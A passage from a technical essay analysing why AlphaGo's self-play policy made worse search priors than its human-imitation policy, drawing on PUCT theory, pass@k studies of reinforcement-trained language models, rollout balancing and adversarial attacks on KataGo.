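Whether β is an exponent or a divisor makes a modest difference for the original policy but a very large one for the sharpened policy. If all the moves have the same average value, the search first tries the sharpened policy's third move after about 1,300 simulations with no rescaling, 120 if β is an exponent and 44,000 if it is a divisor.

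The published description doesn't settle which reading is right, but the exponent reading seems a little more likely, because the superscript is the paper's only notation for the operation itself. Physicists also use β for the inverse of temperature, and a softmax with an inverse temperature of 0.67 is the exponent reading. In favor of the other reading, DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero raises visit counts to the power 1/τ and calls τ the temperature, so the team used the word in its ordinary sense a year later.

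If 0.67 flattened the priors, AlphaGo's search used a broader set of moves than imitation training produced, which fits DeepMind's explanation. In that case, the self-play policy probably had its priors flattened too when DeepMind tested it, and it still did worse, so moderate flattening was not enough.

If the setting of 0.67 sharpened the priors, then, assuming the team tried other values, AlphaGo played better with priors more concentrated than the human move frequencies. That is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's explanation that the human-imitation policy guided search better because its moves were more diverse. The same setting would also have further narrowed the self-play policy, which was already concentrated, and could account for much of its poor result in the test.

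Developers of later engines have tended to flatten their policies' move probabilities. The chess program Leela Chess Zero does this by default, dividing its policy's scores by a temperature above 1. KataGo slightly flattens the priors for the current board position when it generates training games. These choices are only indirect evidence about AlphaGo. A default setting doesn't show that flattening made an engine stronger, and both engines train their policies to predict the results of their own searches, while AlphaGo's self-play policy learned from wins and losses.

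### What a near-zero prior does to the search

How much damage a narrow prior does depends on how the search weighs it against what it finds. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* gives an exact account. Let y_a be the share of simulations that goes to move a, q_a the move's average value and P_a its prior. The shares that PUCT produces approximate the ones that maximize

Σ_a q_a y_a − λ Σ_a P_a log(P_a / y_a)

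The first sum is the average value of the moves, weighted by their shares of the simulations. The second penalizes departures from the prior and is zero when the shares equal the priors. The weight λ is c√N / (m + N), where N is the number of simulations, m the number of legal moves and c the exploration constant. Each new simulation goes to the move whose extra visit would raise this total fastest. DeepMind's engineers designed the PUCT formula by hand, without this optimization problem in mind.

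The best shares have a simple form:

y_a = λ P_a / (α − q_a)

where α is a number that makes the shares add up to 1. A move with a prior of exactly zero gets no share, however good it is, and the paper's proofs assume that every prior is above zero. For small priors the formula is surprisingly forgiving. Take two moves with average values of 0.10 and 0.30 and AlphaGo's exploration constant of 5. The better move's ideal share of simulations is

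| Prior of the better move | After 100 simulations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 8% | 33% | 77% |
| 0.002 | 0.3% | 22% | 75% |
| 0.0003 | 0.05% | 21% | 75% |

After 1,000 simulations it hardly matters whether the prior was 0.002 or 0.0003, because the penalty is large when the search neglects a move the policy likes and small when it favors a move the policy dislikes. The paper also gives the solution for the reverse penalty, under which a move's share of the simulations is proportional to P_a × e^(q_a/λ). The move with a prior of 0.002 would then get only 0.7% of the first 1,000 simulations.

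But the ideal shares assume that the values q_a are known, and a real search can estimate a move's value only by trying it. The move with a prior of 0.002 is first tried early enough to reach a share of about 22% by the 1,000th simulation. The move with a prior of 0.0003 is still untried by then, so its actual share is zero rather than the ideal 21%. A near-zero prior hurts the search mainly by delaying the discovery that a move is good.

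The researchers also tested a program that used the ideal shares directly in place of visit counts. It was a scaled-down version of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, and they ran it on Atari games and simulated robots. On Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 possible actions, the modified program did much better than the original at 5 simulations per move, and the two were comparable from about 24. At 50 simulations, most of the remaining gain came from changing how the program chose moves inside the tree. The researchers suggest this is because deeper positions get few simulations even when the search as a whole gets many. A typical Go position has about 14 times as many moves as Ms. Pac-Man has actions, so a position deep in AlphaGo's tree needs far more simulations before the priors stop mattering.

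### One attempt against many in language models

Researchers have not published a test of flattening on AlphaGo's networks, but they have run similar tests on language models, which write text by drawing one short piece at a time from a probability distribution. The models in these tests are trained in the same two stages as AlphaGo's policy. A base model first learns to predict human text. Then, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it writes solutions to problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the successful solutions more probable.

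Researchers measure the result with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 corresponds to raw play, and pass@k for a large k shows whether the model ever produces the right solution. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves each of two problems 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@64 of 99.9%. A model that solves the first problem 60% of the time and never solves the second has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@64 of 50%. Training that turns the first model into the second therefore raises pass@1 and lowers pass@64.

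Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They used the same prompts and sampling settings for both and drew up to 1,024 solutions per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. On 30 problems from AIME, a 2024 mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

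They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and followed it over time. The held-out test set in the table has 821 problems of the same kind, and MATH500 is easier.

| Training steps | Test set, pass@1 | Test set, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
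| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had barely moved. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Likewise, after a short run, three of the six training methods that Yue and colleagues tried matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the test set, and all six did on MATH500. So narrowing builds up as training continues and is not an automatic result of this kind of training. By step 450 the model had written about 460,000 solutions, roughly a third as many as the 1.28 million games in AlphaGo's self-play stage.

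The experiment by Yue and colleagues that most resembles the flattening test corrected for lost entropy. Training lowers a model's entropy, so they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy equaled the base model's. On one benchmark, this meant increasing the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, which lifted the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model then did slightly better over many attempts than before, but still worse than the base model. They concluded that lost entropy explains only part of the narrowing. In terms of the three-move example, the training had done more than raise every probability to a higher power.

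A penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, although one might expect such a penalty to preserve variety. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat its own base model at every number of attempts. Imitating the stronger model broadened the range of solutions, much as AlphaGo's imitation policy took its candidate moves from strong players.

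### Whether the narrowing is real

The main objection to these results is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and a base model that guesses widely will benefit most. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with its trained version, using another language model to check the reasoning in each solution several times.

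On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained model now led at every number of attempts up to 1,024, though the base model still caught up when only the final answers were scored. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and it had none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the model's training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics problems.

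This weakens the case for narrowing in competition mathematics but does not remove it. The judge was an AI model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers describe as fallible. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand, for 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems that each model solved. They found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's, but these samples are small. Programming is better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming.

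Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that the narrowing is real and trace it to updates on problems the model can already solve. During training, the model attempts each problem eight times. If it solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is practically 100%, since the chance of 256 failures in a row is (7/8)^256, about 10^−15. More training on that problem can't add to what the model can solve, but it still makes the solutions the model already favors more likely and the others less likely.

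They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 problems in 20 passes. From the 5th pass to the 20th, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the full run, the share of training effort on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%.

One of their training methods, REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure, is nearly the one AlphaGo used. The table compares it with the base model and with a method of their own that skips problems the model already solves often enough.

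| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | REINFORCE, pass@256 | Skipping solved problems, pass@1 | Skipping solved problems, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 75.6% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 37.1% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 37.1% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

On MATH-500, the REINFORCE model scored 11 points higher than the base model with one attempt, but lower with four. Skipping solved problems kept most of the gain at one attempt and removed the loss at 256. Part of this came from also using a smaller reward for correct answers, which alone brought the OlympiadBench score back up from 68.7% to 74.6%. The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to only three problems, because the set has 30.

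In a separate experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed all eight times. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks. When they trained only on problems with more successes, pass@256 declined, and the declines grew with the number of successes. They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in ordinary training, though a larger number stopped being solvable later. So the stronger claim of Yue and colleagues, that such training teaches nothing new, is doubtful, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues against it. The finding that training narrows the model has held up better, and *Rebellious Student* (2026), a paper on a possible remedy, describes the narrowing as widely observed.

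Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models and one training set, and they expect that other factors also reduce diversity. Still, stopping training early is a simple way to check their explanation. With the smaller reward for correct answers, pass@256 on MinervaMath was 77.9% after 20 training passes and 79.4% after five, compared with 80.9% for the base model. Stopping early recovered half of the loss but lowered single-attempt accuracy by about 3 points.

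### How far this carries over to Go

The two cases share the feature that matters most for DeepMind's explanation. In both, a model that imitates people is trained further on nothing but success or failure, and it then does better when it has one try but worse when something else can pick from many. The account of wasted updates also applies well to Go. Once the policy gives the best move in a position a probability of 0.3, a search will usually find it, so training that raises the probability to 0.95 helps only when the policy plays without search. AlphaGo's training had no rule to stop updating on such positions.

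Yue and colleagues contrast language models with Go, where they say reinforcement learning can keep improving a policy without an obvious limit. They mean AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. AlphaGo's self-play policy began as a copy of a network trained on human games, so it is closer to the language models.

Sampling differs from tree search, however, in what happens after a good move first comes up. A move with a probability of 0.002 has about a 78% chance of coming up at least once in 750 independent draws, and PUCT first tries such a move after a similar number of simulations. Pass@k gives full credit for one success, because a perfect checker picks it out. A search has only rough estimates of each move's value, so it often has to return to a good move hundreds of times before playing it, and time used on bad candidates leaves less for good ones. A search also has to include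 the opponent's best replies among the moves it considers, a requirement that doesn't arise when a model solves a mathematics problem.

Flattening also does more harm in language models than in AlphaGo. A higher temperature adds randomness to every word of a solution, and one bad choice can ruin hundreds of good ones. In AlphaGo, flattening the priors only brings more moves into the search, which can drop them after a few simulations. So the disappointing result of matching the entropy in language models probably understates how much flattening could have helped AlphaGo's self-play policy. *Rebellious Student* raises a related problem, that methods which encourage diversity everywhere mostly produce surface variation, such as the same reasoning in different words. This is less of a concern in Go, where different moves at least lead to different positions.

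### Could a badly tuned search explain the result?

DeepMind may have tuned its search only for the imitation policy, which would have put the self-play policy at a disadvantage. If self-play only sharpened the move probabilities, the policy was too narrow for the search settings, and flattening the probabilities more would have fixed the problem. In that case, we can conclude little about self-play from the policy's weaker results in search. But if self-play also made the policy worse at identifying good moves, the training was at fault.

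Adjusting the exploration constant c alone could not have solved the problem. When the moves have equal average values, c cancels out and doesn't affect the wait for an untried move. When the favorite looks better, a larger c shortens that wait, but it also increases the prior's influence afterwards, since λ is proportional to c. The number of simulations a better move needs to overtake the favorite grows with the square of c, so doubling c makes that stage four times as long. Adjusting the temperature avoids this conflict because it changes the ratio of the priors. In the sharpened three-move example, an exponent of about 0.17 instead of 0.67 would have given the search the same priors it used for the original policy.

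Bad tuning, especially of the temperature, therefore probably explains some of the gap. The best reason to doubt that it explains the whole gap comes from language models, where the trained model still failed on problems that the base model could solve, even after researchers adjusted its temperature. Retuning can only recover moves that the self-play policy still ranks near the top.

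## Was the self-play policy poor in the positions a search must examine?

Self-play may also have pushed some good moves so far down the policy's ranking that retuning the search would not recover them. This is most likely in positions that rarely arise in games between strong players. A search constantly reaches such positions because it tries weak moves for both sides and must find the replies that punish them.

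### Replies to moves that strong players avoid

Suppose Black can choose between a solid move, worth 0.10 to Black, and an overplay, a greedy move that works unless White finds the one reply that punishes it. The position is worth −0.60 to Black after the punishing reply and 0.30 after White's usual reply. Suppose also that the usual reply has a prior of 0.5, that all other replies can be ignored, and that the search uses AlphaGo's exploration constant and gives untried moves a value of 0. If the punishing reply has a prior of 0.10, the overplay's average value falls below the solid move's after four simulations. If its prior is 0.005, this takes 40 simulations, and until then the search rates the overplay above the solid move. Most positions deep in the tree get fewer than 40 simulations.

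Self-play trains a policy on the punishing reply only in games where a player makes the overplay. Once the overplay has become rare, the policy gets little training on that reply, while its weights keep changing to suit other positions.

Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, described this problem in April 2019 in a forum thread titled *SL vs RL*. He called it a fundamental flaw of AlphaZero's method that it "learns only from games between strong players", because a network used in search often has to refute bad moves that strong players would never make. He wrote that the weak moves in early self-play games don't solve the problem, because the network soon loses what it learned from them. His example was the ladder, a long zigzag chase. He had not yet found a good remedy.

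Two of AlphaGo's input planes gave the network the outcome of each ladder, so ladders were probably not the problem. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) reports that the same kind of input solved the ladder problem for KataGo, and that other programs still misjudge ladders even with thousands of simulations per move. But a programmer can add such an input only for a weakness that someone has already noticed.

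The forum discussion began with a chess policy trained by imitation. In some positions, Black's queen gave check on a square where White could capture it. The policy gave White's king moves probabilities like 0.25 and 0.12 but the winning capture only about 0.005. The search often never tried the capture, so it would give away a queen for a check. chrisw blamed the training games, which were too well played to include such blunders. Coulom replied that reinforcement learning has the same problem. This leaves open whether AlphaGo's self-play policy missed such replies more often than its imitation policy did.

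The self-play policy did meet some weak moves in training. Its opponent was probably the imitation policy in about 18% of training steps, and both players drew their moves at random, so they sometimes played poor ones. It also started as a copy of the imitation policy and trained for only a day. If this explanation is right, that day of training must have made its replies to weak moves worse.

### Did human games cover these positions better?

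About 57,000 of the games AlphaGo imitated, or 35.4%, were handicap games. In a handicap game, White starts far behind and can catch up only if Black makes mistakes, so White often tries moves that a good reply would punish. When Black finds that reply, it becomes a training example. Amateurs also blunder in even games against opponents strong enough to take advantage. AlphaGo may therefore have learned more punishing replies from human games than from games between versions of a single network.

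This explanation is a conjecture. Silver and colleagues don't suggest it, and nobody seems to have tested it, for example by training an imitation policy without the handicap games. The effect may have been small. Players of 6 dan and above avoid most of the moves a search tries, and chrisw's policy had its gap after learning from sensible games. Human games also miss some positions that self-play misses. The best-documented blind spot of self-play Go programs involves large rings of connected stones, which *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes are rare in human games too.

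### Why a stronger player can be a worse simulator

Go programmers had known since 2007, from experiments with rollouts, that a stronger policy can make a search weaker.

Gelly and Silver (2007), in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, worked on the 9 by 9 board with MoGo, then the strongest program at that size. They took position values that another program, RLGO, had learned from self-play, and built policies that mostly chose the move with the highest value. With little randomness, these policies beat MoGo's handwritten rollout rules by a margin of over 90%. Then they used each policy for rollouts in the same search, with 5,000 simulations a move, against the program GnuGo:

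| Rollout policy | Games won against GnuGo |
| --- | --- |
| Random moves | 8.9% |
| Learned from self-play | 9.4% |
| MoGo's handwritten rules | 48.6% |

The learned policy was much slower, but every version ran the same number of simulations, so speed can't explain the result. Gelly and Silver also checked that the learned policy was still the stronger player when games started from their 200 test positions. They suggested that each policy has its own bias, which skews the games it simulates and therefore the average result.

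Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, made this idea precise. Let δ be the change in a position's true value when a player makes an imperfect move. A strong policy keeps the average of δ² small. A balanced policy may make large errors, as long as they cancel out by the end of the game. Its imbalance is

B = E[(E[δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T])²]

The inner average is over simulated games from one position, and the outer average is over positions. B is the squared gap between the average simulated result and the correct result, which is what matters for a rollout.

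They illustrated this with an artificial game of 100 moves, starting from a position worth 0. In one version, the two players take turns and lose an average of 0.1 and 0.2 points a move. Over the game they lose about 5 and 10 points, so the average result is wrong by about 5 points. In the other version, both players lose an average of 0.5 points a move. These players are weaker, but they give a better estimate because each loses about 25 points and the losses cancel, so the average of 30 simulated games is usually within about a point of the true value.

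A policy's errors in a rollout don't always cancel, even though it plays both sides, because the two sides often have different tasks. Suppose White has a group of stones that survives if White defends correctly. The policy finds Black's attack 30% of the time and White's defense 70% of the time, so the group dies in 9% of rollouts. If the policy then learns to find the attack 90% of the time but its defense doesn't improve, it is a stronger player, but the group dies in 27% of rollouts, which is further from the correct figure of zero.

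Silver and Tesauro then used several methods to train simple pattern-based policies on tiny boards. Each policy played a tournament twice, once choosing moves directly and once with a basic search that ran 100 rollouts for every legal move. The table gives Elo ratings, with random play without search rated 0.

| Policy | 5×5, no search | 5×5, with search | 6×6, no search | 6×6, with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
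| Random moves | 0 | 1,031 | 0 | 970 |
| Imitation of a stronger program | 671 | 1,107 | 569 | 1,047 |
| Policy gradient, stopped early | 816 | 1,234 | 531 | 1,104 |
| Policy gradient, 100,000 games | 947 | 1,159 | 850 | 1,023 |
| Trained for balance | 719 | 1,367 | 658 | 1,301 |

The policy gradient method was REINFORCE, which AlphaGo later used for self-play. On the 5 by 5 board, training the policy past the early stopping point made it 131 points stronger without search and 75 points weaker with search. On the 6 by 6 board, it became 319 points stronger without search and 81 points weaker with search. The fully trained policy was the best player without search, but with search the balanced policy was more than 200 points stronger on both boards.

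With search, the imitation policy was 52 points weaker than the fully trained policy gradient policy on the smaller board and 24 points stronger on the larger, so these results don't show that imitation beats self-play. Silver and Tesauro also suspected that the policy gradient method had become too deterministic, which is closer to the explanation that the policy was too narrow than to the explanation that it missed replies.

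*Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice*, by Huang, Coulom and Lin, tested balancing in Erica, a tournament program. Aja Huang later joined the AlphaGo team. On the 9 by 9 board, Erica won 69% of 1,000 games against the program Fuego when its rollout patterns came from imitating strong players, and 78% after balancing. The balanced patterns did not carry over to the full-sized board, where Erica won 33% of 500 games against GNU Go with them and 42% with the imitation patterns. Increasing the weight on playing next to the last move raised the balanced version to 41%.

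### What carries over to priors

A policy's strength without search can be a misleading guide to its usefulness inside search, whether it supplies rollouts or priors, but mostly for different reasons. Every move the policy plays in a rollout affects the result, so its mistakes have to cancel. A prior only affects which moves the search tries, and the search then checks them, so two bad moves with opposite errors don't help it find the one good move.

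In early experiments, Gelly and Silver also used RLGO's learned values inside the search tree, as starting estimates for new moves, with each estimate counting as about 50 simulations. This raised the program's win rate against a higher level of GnuGo from 60% to 69%, and the learned values did better than the handwritten ones. The self-play knowledge that failed in rollouts thus gave the best guidance in the tree, the opposite of what DeepMind found with AlphaGo's policies.

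Huang and colleagues found that their balanced policy gave high weights to some ugly shapes, perhaps because these helped rollouts settle which groups survive. They suspected that such weights would not suit progressive bias, a bonus in the search tree that favors promising moves and fades as simulations accumulate. AlphaGo's bonus for the prior works in much the same way. They expected imitation to remain the preferred method for progressive bias, but had not tested this.

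AlphaGo did not use balancing in either place. Silver and colleagues cite work on balancing as one way to improve rollouts, but they kept their own rollouts simple and relied on the value network to evaluate positions more accurately.

AlphaGo's value network was trained on games in which one policy played both sides to the end and the result became the label. Playing these games was the task in AlphaGo most like a rollout. The self-play policy produced a better value function than the imitation policy did, which suggests that being a stronger player did not make it a worse simulator.

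AlphaGo played better with a value network trained on the self-play policy's games than with one trained on the imitation policy's games. This is also evidence against the explanation that the self-play policy missed important replies. Each position in the value network's training data came just after a random move, often a blunder, and the self-play policy then played both sides to the end of the game. The result of that game was the position's label. If the self-play policy had often failed to punish blunders, the labels would have made them look harmless, and the value network would have learned to misjudge them. So the self-play policy was probably not much worse than the imitation policy at exploiting random mistakes. This evidence is indirect, because a stronger player can miss the best punishment and still win later.

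### How strong self-play programs fail in unfamiliar positions

Nobody has published a test of AlphaGo's self-play policy in unusual positions, but researchers have often run such tests on KataGo, which learns from self-play in the style of AlphaZero.

Wang and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The opponent won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, which they estimate makes KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo ran 10 million simulations a move, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

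A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The trained opponent also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without practicing against either, even though it loses to amateurs. David Wu, KataGo's creator, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

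Wu suggested an explanation for the failure in comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt arise in less than 0.1% of games. He guessed that the network counts a group's liberties by passing partial totals from stone to stone. This works for groups that branch like a tree, but in a ring the totals can go round and include the same liberties repeatedly. Because the shortcut is right in almost every game, training put little pressure on the network to replace it.

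In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of self-play games, at first about 0.08%, from positions with rings. The original opponent soon stopped winning against the updated KataGo when KataGo used search. But after the opponent was trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 simulations a move, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighboring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new opponents against each repaired program.

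| Repaired program | New opponent's method | Simulations a move | Opponent's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Trick involving repeated positions | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Rings, from the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Rings, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
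| Vision transformer | Rings | 65,536 | 78% |

The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defender ran 4,096 simulations a move, so the nine rounds helped. Still, the two repairs that trained on attacks worked better against those attacks than against new ones, even though the differences looked slight to a human. Because the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues doubt that convolution was the cause. They suspect self-play against a single opponent that evaluates positions the same way, but did not test this directly. Another team's network, which combines convolution and a transformer, handled ring positions better but still made mistakes.

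These results show that a program trained by self-play can be extremely strong and still have gaps that 10 million simulations don't close. They are weaker evidence of how often such gaps matter in ordinary play, because the attackers spent a lot of computation looking for the worst ones. No one tried the same attack on a policy trained only on human games, which might have just as many gaps. KataGo's failures also involve its judgment of positions as well as its choice of moves, while DeepMind's test concerned the source of the priors.

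### How to tell missing replies from narrowness

The two explanations lead to different expectations about what would have repaired AlphaGo's self-play policy:

| | Too narrow | Missing replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the right move ranks | Near the top, with a tiny probability | Far down the list |
| Where the search suffers | Wherever the policy's favorite is wrong | Mostly after weak or unusual moves |
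| Flattening the priors | Would recover most of the loss | Would help little |
| Training on varied positions | Would help little, as training still narrows the policy | Would recover most of the loss |

The replies to chrisw included remedies of both kinds. One programmer, trulses, recommended a higher temperature or an entropy bonus, and another, H. G. Muller, recommended training on games where a strong player crushes a weak one or where one move is random. chrisw added 0.005 to every move's probability.

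A fix like his can work in a chess position where the king is in check, because there are only a few legal moves. Raising the probabilities to the power of one quarter would cut the ratio of the king move's probability to the queen capture's from 50 to less than 3. But adding 0.005 to each of the roughly 250 legal moves in a Go position would add 1.25 in total, when the original probabilities sum to only 1, and Pascutto had already found that minimum probabilities weakened Leela. If the punishing reply ranks 80th, flattening the policy also raises the probabilities of dozens of useless moves.

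One experiment gives direct evidence that training on unfamiliar positions can teach the missing moves. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, describes Wu's work on a Go problem from a 1713 collection. The problem's strange shapes had defeated every program tried on it. Wu trained KataGo for a week on 28 GPUs, starting about 70% of its self-play games from positions in the problem, without giving it the moves that humans believe are best. KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising tactics humans had found and suggested new ones. It still needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on the right move in some lines, and Wu did not run a controlled comparison.

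Changing where games start is also practical on a larger scale. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* describes Go-Exploit (2023), a version of AlphaZero that changes the starting positions to learn from fewer games, rather than to teach replies to bad moves.

Each of the value network's training games included a random move, and the positions just after those moves were unfamiliar to the self-play policy. Starting the policy's own training games from such positions would have given it practice at punishing mistakes. If it had then guided search as well as the human-imitation policy did, while staying as concentrated on a few moves as before, narrowness could not have been the main cause of the gap. The results with KataGo suggest that this training would have worked best for the kinds of mistakes it included, and a single random move covers only some of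 those that a search explores.

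## Was policy-gradient training itself at fault?

The self-play policy learned only from who won each game, which is weak evidence about any single move. Updates based on such evidence are mostly noise, and later updates can undo what earlier ones taught. If either problem was serious, policy-gradient training could have damaged the policy's move probabilities in ways that play without search would not reveal. DeepMind's next programs learned from the search instead, and they became much stronger.

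### One result for a whole game

Eric Jang gives an example of the problem in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*. Two equally strong policies play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 to 49. Both play as usual in 99 of the games, but in the other, the winner happens to find one better move. Training that reinforces the winner's moves then has one useful example among 30,000 moves, and nothing in the data identifies it. The score is also little evidence that the winner played better, because two equal players will often differ by more than two wins in 100 games.

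Jang says that millions of games can still give a useful signal. AlphaGo's self-play stage had 1.28 million games, which was enough for the policy to learn some things but not others.

In the earlier position with three plausible moves, the moves win 55%, 54% and 40% of their games, and the policy plays them with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the policy plays the second move and loses, the update, in units of the step size, lowers that move's logit by 0.6 and raises the first move's by 0.4 and the third move's by 0.2. The bad third move becomes more probable because a good move lost. The policy plays the second move and loses in 18% of games. The update that matters is the average over games, which changes the third move's logit by only −0.046. A typical single update is about nine times larger.

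The policy needs about 300 games to learn that the third move is bad and about 50,000 to learn that the first is better than the second, if we count something as learned once the average update is twice as large as its random error. Real positions rarely repeat, so the network has to pool what it learns from similar ones. Even so, 1.28 million games were probably plenty to learn to avoid clearly bad moves, but far too few to learn to choose reliably between close ones in most kinds of position.

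Luck can also make a policy narrower. Suppose two moves each win exactly half their games and the policy plays them equally often. If each game initially changes the gap between their logits by 0.1, then after 100 games luck alone typically opens a gap of about 1, which turns the even split into roughly 70 to 30. The updates shrink as the split becomes more uneven, so the policy is slower to return to an even split than it was to leave it.

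This hardly matters in raw play, because the two moves win equally often, but it can matter a lot in a search. One of the moves may win by force, yet win only half of the policy's own games because the policy usually misses the follow-up. The search could find that follow-up, but only if the move's prior is high enough for the search to explore it.

### Did later updates undo earlier ones?

In a 2017 Reddit Q&A, a reader asked why AlphaGo Zero's training was so stable, given that it didn't practice against older versions of itself. David Silver replied that learning from the search seemed much more stable than making small policy improvements by gradient updates, which "can potentially forget previous improvements". He was comparing general methods and gave no measurements, so his remark is expert judgment rather than a finding about the 2015 policy.

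In the same session, Thomas Anthony, who had developed a similar method called Expert Iteration, suggested two causes of instability. One is the problem Coulom described, that a policy forgets how to play positions it no longer reaches. The other is that it can learn to exploit a weakness instead of learning to play well. If its opponent, a copy of itself, misplays certain positions, the policy wins by heading for them. The moves that lead there become more probable, even if a correct reply would refute them. The policy starts to unlearn the habit only once the opponent learns that reply.

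A search makes the second problem less likely because it often finds the opponent's better reply before the network has learned to head for such a position. Anthony's team also ruled out some other explanations for why their method was stable. AlphaGo Zero trained on its latest 500,000 games and replaced only 25,000 of them at a time, which might have prevented sudden changes. But Anthony's program stayed stable even when the team generated all new training data at every iteration.

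AlphaGo's pool of past opponents only partly protected its self-play policy from forgetting, because every opponent in the pool descended from the same imitation policy and probably shared many of its weaknesses.

### What the win rate rules out

The self-play policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy. It could not have done so if its training had been mostly noise, or if it had forgotten as much as it learned. So policy-gradient training made the policy better at playing without search.

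But a win rate reflects only the positions that come up in raw games. Suppose the policy no longer chose the right reply in positions that arise in 5% of its games, and lost all of those games as a result. Its win rate would fall by at most 5 percentage points, which gains elsewhere could easily hide. A raw game tests only about 75 of the policy's choices, while a five-second search may apply the policy to 2,000 positions in a single turn.

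The noise and forgetting explanation therefore works only if the damage was concentrated in close choices, unlikely moves and unusual positions, where raw play didn't expose it. Noise and forgetting would then be a possible cause of the narrow probabilities and missing replies that could have weakened the search, rather than a competing explanation. If this is right, a less noisy training target should produce better priors from the same kind of self-play.

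### Letting the search teach the policy

DeepMind made the change in two steps. It first trained the Lee Sedol version's value network on fast games that the whole program played against itself. According to Silver and colleagues, the team repeated this several times, so each new value network could learn from games by a stronger program. They later called this an initial step towards AlphaGo Zero.

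AlphaGo Zero also trained its policy on the search. It used one network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result, and began with random weights. Training repeated these steps:

1. In each position, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, with the current network supplying the priors and values. For the position on the board, it mixed the priors with random noise, giving the noise a weight of 25%, so that it sometimes tried moves the network would have ignored.
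2. It turned the number of simulations N through each move into a probability, π_a = N_a^(1/τ) / Σ_b N_b^(1/τ), and drew its move with those odds. The temperature τ was 1 for the first 30 moves, so a move with half the simulations had a 50% chance. After that τ was close to 0, and the program played the most visited move.
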